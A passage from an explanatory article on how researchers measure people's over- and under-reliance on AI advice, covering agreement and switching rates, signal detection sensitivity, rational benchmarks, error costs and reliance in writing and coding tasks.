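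Accuracy in the example rises from 130/200 (65%) to 147/200 (73.5%), while the AI alone would score 160/200 (80%). The agreement rate of 84.5% overstates how heavily people relied on the AI. They had already chosen the same answer as the AI on 130 of the 200 decisions before they saw its advice, so most of the agreement was coincidence.

The over-reliance rate has a similar weakness. Of the 31 wrong outputs that people accepted, 19 matched the answer they had already given. In those cases the AI failed to correct a mistake and may have made people surer of it, but it did not lead them to abandon a right answer. People started with a right answer and received a wrong output in 20 cases, and they switched to the wrong answer in 12 of them. A hospital can use the 31 out of 40 to measure how many AI errors get past its staff, while a researcher studying how often the AI misleads people needs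 the 12 out of 20, which is 1 − RSR.

The under-reliance rate of about 14% understates how often people rejected advice they needed, because in most of the cases in its denominator the person was already right. In the 50 cases where people did need the advice, they rejected it 20 times.

Published figures for "over-reliance" can also differ because researchers use different denominators. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review defines it as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. On the invented data, that gives 12/70, or 17%, while the traditional formula gives 77.5%. To address this problem, Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026), in *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*, rewrite the existing measures as probabilities and calculate them all on one synthetic data set. In that notation, the traditional rate is the probability of a wrong final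 answer given wrong advice, and 1 − RSR is the same probability given wrong advice and a right first answer. If a trial publishes all eight counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

As an alternative for wrong advice, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) suggests simply comparing people's accuracy before and after they see it. In the example, people were right in 20 of the 40 cases with wrong advice before seeing it and in 9 afterwards, a fall of 27.5 percentage points. This measure accounts for what people knew beforehand and doesn't require deciding which outcomes to exclude. However, it covers only wrong advice, and in an art task that Liu reanalysed, the participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

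Researchers do not always measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. If a study measures only over-reliance, a warning that makes people ignore the AI altogether will look like a success. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR, and eight each under-reliance, agreement and switching. Five of the 13 that measured over-reliance did not report under-reliance, though one of them did report RAIR. Five experiments reported accuracy for only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, which in the example rises from 20/70 to 38/70.

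For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, sees advice of 600 km and settles on 450 km, the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it gives erratic values when the two are close. On yes-or-no questions, the weight is either 0 or 1 whenever the advice differs from the first answer, so the average weight is the switch rate. Like the switch rate, the weight of advice does not show whether the change improved the answer.

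Published versions of this formula differ, so it is worth checking before copying. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, print it with absolute values, which would give a person who moved 50 km away from the advice the same score as one who moved 50 km towards it.

### Whether people can tell right advice from wrong

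RAIR or RSR alone gives little information about discrimination. In the example, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 30 of the 50 cases where it was right and 12 of the 20 where it was wrong. Both rates are 60%, so these people showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Signal detection theory provides a scale for this ability. It separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how ready they are to give one response over the other. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", as the distance between the averages of the two kinds of case, measured in standard deviations. At zero, a person cannot tell them apart. The readiness to respond is the criterion, *c*. To apply the theory to advice, take only the disagreements and let *H* be the share of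 right advice that people adopt (RAIR) and *F* the share of wrong advice that they adopt (1 − RSR). Then:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the example, *H* and *F* are both 0.6, which gives d′ = 0 and *c* = −0.25. The negative criterion means people leaned towards switching.

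*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas for tests in which people check AI-assisted work, but counts a corrected error as a hit. This reverses the sign of *c* and leaves d′ unchanged. The paper describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. The right criterion depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often the AI is right, and finding it requires a rational benchmark.

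Accuracy rose in the example despite the lack of discrimination because the AI was right in 50 of the 70 disagreements. Switching at random therefore helped more often than it hurt. If people adopt the same share *s* of right and wrong opposing advice, and never change an answer that the AI shares, then

final accuracy = own accuracy + *s* × (AI accuracy − own accuracy)

With *s* = 0.6, this gives 65% + 0.6 × 15% = 74%. The observed figure is half a point lower because three people changed an answer they shared with the AI, two for the worse and one for the better. People without discrimination can never do better than the AI or their own unaided answers, whichever is more accurate. With perfect discrimination, the people in the example would have been right on 180 of the 200 decisions, even if they had repeated every mistake they shared with the AI.

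Including the decisions on which people and the AI agreed from the start can lead to overestimates of discrimination. Over all 200 decisions, final answers matched right advice 86% of the time and wrong advice 77.5% of the time, which would give a d′ of 0.34. That apparent skill comes from what people knew before they saw the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment comes close to the invented case. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and selected the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which means they adopted wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice. They were reluctant to change their minds whatever the AI advised, which explains the high RSR better than Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation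 that people could recognise wrong advice.

The formula above also accounts for the change in their accuracy. These participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 50% of the time. Moving about 29% of the way from their accuracy to the AI's gives 53.9%, which matches their final accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly here, rather than rising as it did in the example with the same lack of discrimination, because this AI was less accurate than the people it advised.

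A second group saw the advice with the influential words in each review highlighted. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9% (p = 0.05), and their RSR, at 69.5%, did not differ significantly from the first group's. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. They may be right, but a significant change in one measure and a non-significant change in another do not show that the changes differ. Adoption of right advice was 9.3 points higher and adoption of wrong advice was 2.4 points higher. The evidence that the second group was better at telling right advice from wrong is the 6.9-point difference between these increases. Based on the published test statistics, that difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, if the two increases can be treated as independent.

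Larger collections of data show that people can tell right advice from wrong, but only a little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions, from fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of false news. When advice contradicted their own answer, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63, which is a clear bias towards keeping one's own answer. Here too, the 80% reflects that bias more than an ability to spot wrong advice.

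Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute the procedure's higher accuracy partly to people being poor at telling right advice from wrong and partly to people using too little advice. Their pooled figures suggest that the main problem is too little use. The second person's d′ is about 0.48, barely better than the earlier 0.43, but the second person sided with the AI far more often, which helps because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. Pooling hides differences between data sets, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

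Doctors in the ear trial were better at telling the model's right diagnoses from its wrong ones. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its diagnosis in at least 84% of cases where it was right and at most 33% of cases where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of roughly 1.5, although the figure is less certain because their two answers were three months apart.

### Small cells and repeated decisions

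The outcomes that matter most for over-reliance are usually the rarest. In the example, RSR depends on only 20 of the 200 decisions, so the estimate of 40% (8/20) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%. The RAIR estimate of 60% is a little more precise, with an interval of 46% to 72%. The best estimate from this trial is no discrimination, meaning no difference between the rates of adopting right and wrong advice, but the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 25 percentage points in either direction.

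The problem gets worse when researchers calculate the measures for each person. If ten people made the 200 decisions, each would supply about two cases for RSR, and a person with two cases can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Some people would have no cases at all. Liu calculates a participant's RAIR and RSR only when the denominator is above zero. This is unavoidable, but it can skew the average RSR. Participants who were never right when the AI was wrong have no RSR, so the average leaves out some of the people least able to catch the AI's errors.

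Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem for d′, because they make Φ⁻¹ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to the count and one to the total. A person who adopted wrong advice in none of three cases would then get a rate of 0.5/4, or 12.5%, instead of zero. With so few cases, the correction changes the result a lot, and the same paper advises estimating sensitivity across several test items.

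The intervals above are also too narrow because they were calculated as if repeated decisions by one person were independent. Suppose that each of the ten people supplied two of the 20 cases, and that four of them always kept their own answer while six always switched to the AI's. RSR would still be 8/20, but the second case from each person would add no information. The evidence would then be 4 people out of 10, and the interval would widen to about 17% to 69%. Real people are less consistent than this, so the right interval is somewhere between this one and the one calculated from all 20 cases.

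Decisions about the same case are also not independent. If all 20 decisions involve the same two wrong outputs, the result may reflect those outputs more than how people treat AI errors in general. Researchers can account for both people and cases by fitting a multilevel model, which estimates how much each varies. A simpler method is the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure many times on random resamples of the data. It has to resample whole people, with all their decisions, because resampling single decisions would treat them as independent.

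### What older measures missed in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed four answer-first studies to find out what agreement rates don't measure. They report totals of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the studies as they describe them add up to 314 clinicians and about 14,000 decisions. The clinicians looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, abnormal heartbeats on ECG traces, spinal fractures on X-rays, and bleeding or inflammation in endoscopy videos.

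The reanalysis includes two less familiar measures. The influence index is the agreement between clinician and AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, with both adjusted for chance. Self-anchoring bias compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice (010) with the odds of correcting it (011). A value above 1 means clinicians kept the wrong answer more often than they corrected it.

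| | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| Agreement rate | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Decisions changed after advice | 6% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |

Agreement rates alone would hide the difference between the MRI and X-ray studies. The rates are almost the same, yet the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed about a quarter of their decisions and the radiologists reading MRI scans changed almost none. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI 80%. Two independent judges with those accuracies would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions, so the radiologists' 71% agreement with the AI is barely more than coincidence would produce. The self-anchoring figure shows that they also passed up most of the corrections the AI offered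 them.

The influence index also has a limitation, since moving towards wrong advice raises it as much as moving towards right advice. Campagner and colleagues nevertheless cite the X-ray study's high index as evidence of better decisions. In that study, the orthopaedists with low confidence had the highest index of any subgroup (0.46), but slightly more of their changes worsened the decision than improved it.

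They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. People score higher for resolving disagreements with the AI correctly and for correcting an error they shared with it. When their answer stays the same, they score higher for becoming more confident if they and the AI are both right, or less confident if both are wrong. The score uses information that RAIR and RSR discard, but it gives a lower score to a doctor who is rightly certain from the start, because their confidence cannot rise any further. This may partly explain why the scores were so low, at 28% for the MRI study and about 50% for the others.

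The invented data do not support another of their arguments, that odds ratios are more precise than RAIR and RSR because the calculation uses every decision in the trial. Their measure of automation bias compares the odds of giving in to wrong advice (100) with the odds of resisting it (101). In the example, this ratio is (12/188) / (8/192), or about 1.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 4. The uncertainty still comes from the same 20 decisions, and including the other 180 barely reduces it.

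The difference between the MRI and X-ray studies is large enough to illustrate why first answers matter, but the finer comparisons are less reliable. Seven orthopaedists each read 12 images, for a total of only 84 decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, a 72% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, yet the published intervals for subgroups of these orthopaedists are only one or two points wide. The subgroup agreement rates also range from 73% to 80%, so they cannot average to the overall rate of 72%.

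## Judging whether people relied too much or too little

If the people in the invented trial had copied the AI's answer in all 200 decisions, they would have been right 80% of the time instead of 73.5%. They would also have accepted all 40 of the AI's wrong answers, raising their over-reliance rate from 77.5% to 100%. Judged by that rate alone, their behavior would have been the worst possible, even though they made more correct decisions.

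Their under-reliance rate would have fallen to zero, but the over-reliance and under-reliance rates together don't show whether the trade-off was worthwhile. That depends on what people could have known when they decided and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Judging by results or by what people could know

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "outcome-graded reliance" for the usual standard, under which following wrong advice is always a mistake. Fok and Weld object that this standard can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose an AI recommends approving two loan applications that match in every recorded detail, and the loan officer agrees both times. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer is judged to have relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied in the second.

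Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which means following whichever party is more likely to be right, given what the person knows at the time. By this standard, someone who follows a far more accurate AI when it makes one of its rare errors has not over-relied.

The same reasoning applies to people who reject advice. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that a person may have good reason to think their own judgement is more likely to be right and still be wrong. This matters most when chance affects the outcome, as it does when a judge predicts whether a defendant will return to court. The two standards differ much less when the person could have spotted the error.

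Strategy-graded verdicts depend on what the person is assumed to know. If people know only their own and the AI's past performance, their best policy is to always follow whichever has the better record, so the person and AI together can't beat the better of the two. They can do better if the person recognises unusual cases, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Knowing what kind of error the AI tends to make also helps. Fok and Weld note that if it rarely raises a false alarm, a person can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones.

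### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this standard into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were responding to a contradiction in published trials. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. Yet when researchers look at individual decisions, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

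The calculation starts with a full description of the decision problem:

1. the cases, and the right answer to each;
2. the information available, which consists of the details of the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer;
3. the choice, which is between the person's answer and the AI's;
4. the payoff, such as 50 cents for each right final answer.

The researcher then imagines a rational decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases that look like the present one, and who always follows whichever is right more often. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker follows the AI. Participants over-rely if they follow the AI more often than that and under-rely if they follow it less often. Because this definition concerns a rate, a single decision can't count as over-reliance.

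Four payoffs show how much was lost and why:

- The **baseline** is the payoff from always following the same party, whichever of the two is better.
- The **benchmark** is the rational decision-maker's payoff.
- The **benchmark at the observed rate** is the payoff of a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
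- The **observed payoff** is what the participants earned.

The gap between the second and third payoffs is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the third and fourth is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the 200-decision example, people disagreed with the AI 70 times, adopted its answer in 42 of those cases and ended up right in 38. The counts don't show what people could see, so the table shows results under three assumptions about that. Each right answer is worth one point.

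| What people could see | Best policy | Benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes one disagreement from another | Follow the AI in all 70 | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| A label showing whether the AI's confidence is high or low | Follow it in the 42 high-confidence cases | 54 | 0 | 16 |
| Enough to settle every case | Follow it in the 50 cases where it is right | 70 | 8 | 24 |

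If all the disagreements look alike, following the AI is always the better choice, because it is right in 50 of the 70. A rational decision-maker who could follow it only 42 times would have to choose those cases at random and would expect to be right in 38, the same number as the participants. Their whole loss therefore comes from relying too little.

The second row assumes that the AI was right in 38 of the 42 high-confidence cases and 12 of the 28 low-confidence ones. The best policy is to follow the AI when its confidence is high and otherwise keep one's own answer, which gives 38 + 16 = 54 right answers. The participants followed the AI at exactly the right rate but ignored the confidence label, so poor discrimination accounts for all 16 points they lost. In the third row, the highest possible score with 42 switches is 62, which is 8 below the benchmark and 24 above the participants'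 score.

The participants' answers are the same in every row, so a researcher who doesn't know what information the participants had can't tell whether they needed to follow the AI more often or choose better when to follow it.

This makes the benchmark hard to estimate in a real trial, where almost every case is unique, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits for it. For the upper limit, they treat the right answer to each case as knowable, as in the third row. This exaggerates what anyone could have achieved. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, work out whether people or the AI did better in each group, and use separate data to check that the pattern holds.

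### Reanalysing three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than the benchmark, but that most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have recovered little of the loss, and participants needed help to see which answers were likely to be wrong. The main analysis used the upper limit, which can inflate the discrimination loss, but the lower limit led to the same conclusion.

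In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have scored higher by always following it, whichever type of explanation they saw. Even perfect use of their own judgement would have added little. A trial like this can show whether people follow a better AI often enough, but it gives them almost no opportunity to improve on it.

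The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, compared answer-first and advice-first designs. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and either saw the AI's prediction from the start or made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right rate of reliance without making them better at recognising the AI's errors.

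The method assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. The discrimination loss also combines two problems that may need different remedies, misjudging the AI's chance of being right and misjudging one's own.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, every mistake has counted equally. In the 70 disagreements, participants could make two kinds of mistake. They kept a wrong answer 20 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer 12 times when the AI was wrong. The table compares their losses with those of two simple policies.

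| | Both mistakes cost 1 | Giving up a right answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 20 | 100 |
| Never follow the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Observed behaviour | 20 + 12 = 32 | 20 + (12 × 5) = 80 |

If giving up a right answer loses as many points as keeping a wrong one, people relied too little and would have done best by always following the AI. If it loses five times as many, they relied too much and would have done best by ignoring the AI. The verdict changes at a ratio of 50/20, or 2.5, where all three policies lose 50 points and it makes no difference how often people follow the AI. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoffs rather than by the distance from the ideal rate.

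A ratio of five needs a justification, because a patient with an undetected cancer is harmed just as much whether the doctor missed it alone or abandoned the right diagnosis because of the AI. One possible justification is that the AI and the doctors make different kinds of error. If the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers and the doctors' are mostly needless follow-up tests, following the AI's errors does more harm on average than the errors doctors make alone.

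These policies ignore any evidence about the particular case. When people have some, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* supplies a formula for how strong it should be before they reject the AI's answer. Leaving out separate rewards for correct decisions, the threshold is

(chance the AI is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

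For the disagreements in the example, if both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 2.5 × 1 = 2.5, so people should reject the AI's answer only if the evidence is at least 2.5 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With the five-to-one ratio, the threshold is 2.5 × 1/5 = 0.5, so they should follow the AI only if the evidence is at least twice as likely to appear when the AI is right as when it is wrong.

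Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, suggest another way to weight the mistakes, using the F-score, a standard summary of a classifier's performance. They illustrate it with F0.5, which penalises accepting wrong advice more than rejecting right advice. On the example, however, always following the AI still scores highest, at 83.3%, compared with 82.5% for the observed behaviour and 80.9% for never following it. The weight in an F-score is not the ratio of the harm done by each mistake, so it is hard to know what stakes it represents. A direct statement of how harmful each mistake is would be easier to discuss and challenge.

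People may still disagree about how much weight each kind of error deserves. Liu and colleagues give the example of algorithms that rank college applicants for admission or financial aid. Colleges often use them to increase the share of admitted students who enrol, while others may care more about students' academic success or campus diversity. A researcher who can't settle such a dispute can report the ratio of weights at which the verdict changes and let readers apply their own.

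Costs can also differ between an organisation and the person making the decision. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, include the effort of working out an answer. In their model, it pays a person to accept the AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a worker earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem. A worker who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time, because accepting it is worth 3.9 pence on average and solving the problem is worth 3.8 pence after subtracting the effort. This is sensible for the worker, but the employer gets worse decisions. Better training in spotting errors would not remove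 the worker's reason to accept the AI's answer.

### People appointed to catch errors

One objection to the benchmark is that a reviewer who always agrees with the AI can meet it. If the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, they have failed, however accurate the AI is. Raees and Papangelis call such agreement mere compliance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, requires overseers to be able to notice signs of a problem and to have the means to stop or override the system. A reviewer who copies every answer may have those means but never uses them.

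The payoff should include the value of catching errors. A caught error may be worth more than one corrected decision, for example if the developers can then fix a fault that would have affected thousands of others. In the example, people ended up right on 9 of the AI's 40 wrong answers and wrong on 22 of its 160 right ones. Their review was therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an error was more than about 2.4 times the harm of spoiling a right answer (22/9). A reviewer who always agreed with the AI would catch no errors and spoil no right answers, so the results would be the same as with no reviewer, but the reviewer would still have to be paid. Measured by the payoff, such a reviewer is useless as a safeguard, even if accepting the AI's answer was the best bet in every individual case.

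This reply is convincing as long as the payoff covers everything the reviewer is there to do, which is hard to achieve in practice. A trial of 200 ordinary cases may not include the rare, serious failure that justified appointing a reviewer. Some purposes of review are also hard to value, and Liu and colleagues warn that evaluations tend to undervalue things like the dignity and autonomy of the people affected. When participants are meant to act as a safeguard, researchers should therefore report how many errors the participants caught as well as the total payoff. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds a reason to report the criterion too, since a system can change how much evidence people demand before accepting an answer while leaving their accuracy unchanged.

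### More reliance can accompany better or worse decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who follow an AI equally often can make decisions of very different quality. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person follows its advice on seven. The person scores 100% if those are the seven the AI got right, but 40% if they include all three of its errors.

Two explanations can also lead to equal accuracy while changing behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose people follow this AI half the time, cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and are right half the time. With one new type of explanation, they follow it only 30% of the time, but their accuracy rises to 60% because they now follow only right advice. With another, they follow it 90% of the time and their accuracy also rises to 60%, although every time they reject its advice, they are wrong to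 do so. If a trial reported only accuracy, the two explanations would appear equally good.

Schoeffer and colleagues say that people over-rely when they agree with the AI more often than it is right, and under-rely when they agree less often. A perfect score requires the two rates to match, but matching them is a poor goal for people who can't tell right advice from wrong. In the 200-decision example, people agreed with the AI 84.5% of the time and it was right 80% of the time, so they over-relied by this definition. But they would have been right more often if they had always agreed with it.

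The same problem affects an experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, in which Liu, Lai and Tan tested explanations of an AI's predictions. With one type of explanation, participants agreed with the AI on 85.9% of cases and were right on 61.5%, while the AI was right on about 67%. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that these participants over-relied. But when the participants rejected the AI's advice, the advice was right about 70% of the time, so they too would have done better by agreeing every time. If the AI's accuracy is all that matters, they relied too little.

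Even a person who beats the AI may have been lucky. Someone who rejects advice at random beats the AI whenever more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 60 of 100 questions, a person who rejects five answers at random has about a 31% chance of beating it. To show that people improve on an AI, a trial therefore needs enough rejections to rule out chance, however many decisions it contains.

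An experiment by Holstein and colleagues shows that reliance can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. A second group also earned a bonus for every photograph they classified correctly themselves, and a third earned that bonus only when the AI's confidence was low.

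| | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Holstein and colleagues report both differences in accuracy as statistically significant and conclude that the targeted bonus improved decisions while the general one harmed them. But the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to detect reliably with 60 people per group. The large fall in measured reliance is much better established, though it overstates how far people stopped using the AI's advice, because some participants said they chose to solve photographs themselves to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the AI.

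## Measuring reliance in conversation, writing and programming

In the photograph experiment, people either accepted the AI's answer or worked out their own, so the researchers could count how often they did each. Reliance is harder to measure when someone spends an afternoon writing a report with a chatbot, because they make hundreds of smaller choices. They may use its outline, argue with one paragraph and rewrite another, and the finished report has no answer key.

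### Why accept-or-reject measures break down

The formulas for agreement and switching apply only when a person has an answer, sees the AI's and chooses between them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a language model often includes no such choice. A user who asks for a report outline and then writes every sentence alone has accepted no text, yet the outline determines what the report covers. A model may also give arguments for two options without recommending either. If the user agrees with its case for one option and then chooses the other, it is unclear whether they relied on the model.

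Many outputs are partly right, so whether people accept or reject a whole output shows little about how they judged each part. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each person saw three responses of three main paragraphs, and two of the responses contained a paragraph that broke one of the user's stated requirements. One such paragraph recommended waiting two weeks for a lock the user needed within a week. Half the participants first answered questions about their preferences, and the figures here combine both halves.

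Participants accepted 45% of the faulty responses unchanged. In about one in six, they asked for a change to another part and left the error in place, so they kept the faulty paragraph in 61% overall. A request for changes was poor evidence that someone had spotted the error. Participants asked for changes to 55% of the faulty responses but named the error in only 34%, and they asked for changes to almost a third of the faultless ones, often because they preferred a different option.

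People did not always remove the errors they noticed. When the researchers explained the errors at the end, participants said they had noticed 162 of the 360, but they had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of those cases. Some may have thought the requirement unimportant, and others may have said they noticed errors that they recognized only in hindsight.

### Comparing the AI's text with the final text

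For writing and programming, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's output the user keeps. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the AI's draft into the final text. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Component-level acceptance records which parts of the output, such as individual claims or functions, the user kept.

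Text similarity and the share of claims kept can differ widely. Suppose an AI drafts a report of ten claims, each 20 words long, and two of the claims are false. The user deletes one false claim, rewrites four true ones in entirely new words and leaves the other five unchanged. Deleting 20 words and replacing 80 amounts to 100 edits to a 200-word draft, so the similarity is 50%. But the user kept nine of the ten claims, including one of the two false ones.

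The error acceptance rate is therefore also 50%, but only by coincidence. The table adds two users who start from the same draft.

| What the user did | Similarity to the draft | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted one false claim and rewrote four true ones | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Deleted one true claim and rewrote four other true ones | 50% | 2 of 2 |
| Corrected one wrong word in each false claim | 99% | 0 of 2 |

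Measured by similarity, the third user appears the most reliant on the AI, but they accepted none of its errors. Similarity also misrepresents the first user's judgement. They kept all eight true claims and only one of the two false ones, but they left half of each kind word for word, which makes them appear completely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Two false claims are too few, though, to show how well they can spot errors in general.

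Counting by claim takes more work because someone has to split the text into claims and check each one. Software can help with the splitting. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide a chatbot's answers about research papers into claims and match them with claims in the papers. Part of the checking relies on similarity of meaning, so a false claim that differs from its source by a single word might still pass, and a person needs to check at least a sample.

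Text similarity also needs a baseline, because two people writing about the same subject will use some of the same words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people complete two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, responses averaged 0.676 with the suggestion and 0.642 without it. Most of the similarity therefore came from the shared subject, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.093 to 0.108, which was barely significant.

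Yet 37 of the 47 participants said they had used the suggestion. Of those, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and only ten mentioned wording, so the similarity scores may have missed much of its influence. Welzel and Vincent describe what they measured as adoption rather than over-reliance, because the suggestions contained no deliberate errors and nobody assessed the quality of the writing.

Using a language model can change the position a writer takes. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), extensive use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Counting false claims would not detect that change.

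### Checking behaviour and delayed outcomes

Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether users check the AI's outputs, for example by opening sources or asking follow-up questions. Heavy use with little checking may be a warning sign even when the outputs are right.

The checking that a trial measures has to be the kind that could reveal the error. Zheng and colleagues logged how often participants opened the sources behind each paragraph, but the planted errors agreed with those sources. Someone who opened the source on the smart lock would have confirmed the two-week wait without learning that it broke the one-week deadline. To find the error, they had to compare the response with the list of requirements, which was already on screen and took no click to read. Reading time was not much more informative, since it was about the same for faulty and faultless responses among participants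 who had answered questions about their preferences.

For tasks without a correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users got the outcome they wanted. They define appropriate reliance as relying on the model and succeeding, and over-reliance as relying on it and failing. Under-reliance is when users fail without the model but could have succeeded only by relying on it. Researchers can assess a factual search immediately, but may have to wait days or weeks to learn whether a plan worked or whether relationship advice left someone better off.

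Unlike the definition of under-reliance, the definition of over-reliance leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs with letters drafted by a chatbot and 90 are turned down. All 90 would count as over-reliant, although most might have been turned down anyway. It would be fairer to count only the rejected applicants who would have succeeded without the chatbot. Randomly assigning another group to write their own letters would show the net effect. If 15 of every 100 people in that group were hired, the chatbot reduced the number hired by about five per 100.

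Long delays make attrition a problem too. If people whose plans failed are less likely to answer a follow-up survey, the AI's advice will look better than it was.

### The offloading score

A programmer can keep every line an AI wrote after planning the work and testing each part, or after typing a single request. To separate these cases, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how much of the work a person handed over. They do so by comparing what the person did with a counterfactual workflow, an estimate of how an average person would have done the same task without AI:

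1. Software records the user's clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots.
2. A language model groups these into *n* steps, such as editing a layout or testing a button.
3. A language model identifies the steps in which the user had help from AI.
4. For each of these, it writes out the steps that an average person would have needed without AI.
5. Substituting these for the AI-assisted steps gives a counterfactual workflow of *m* steps.

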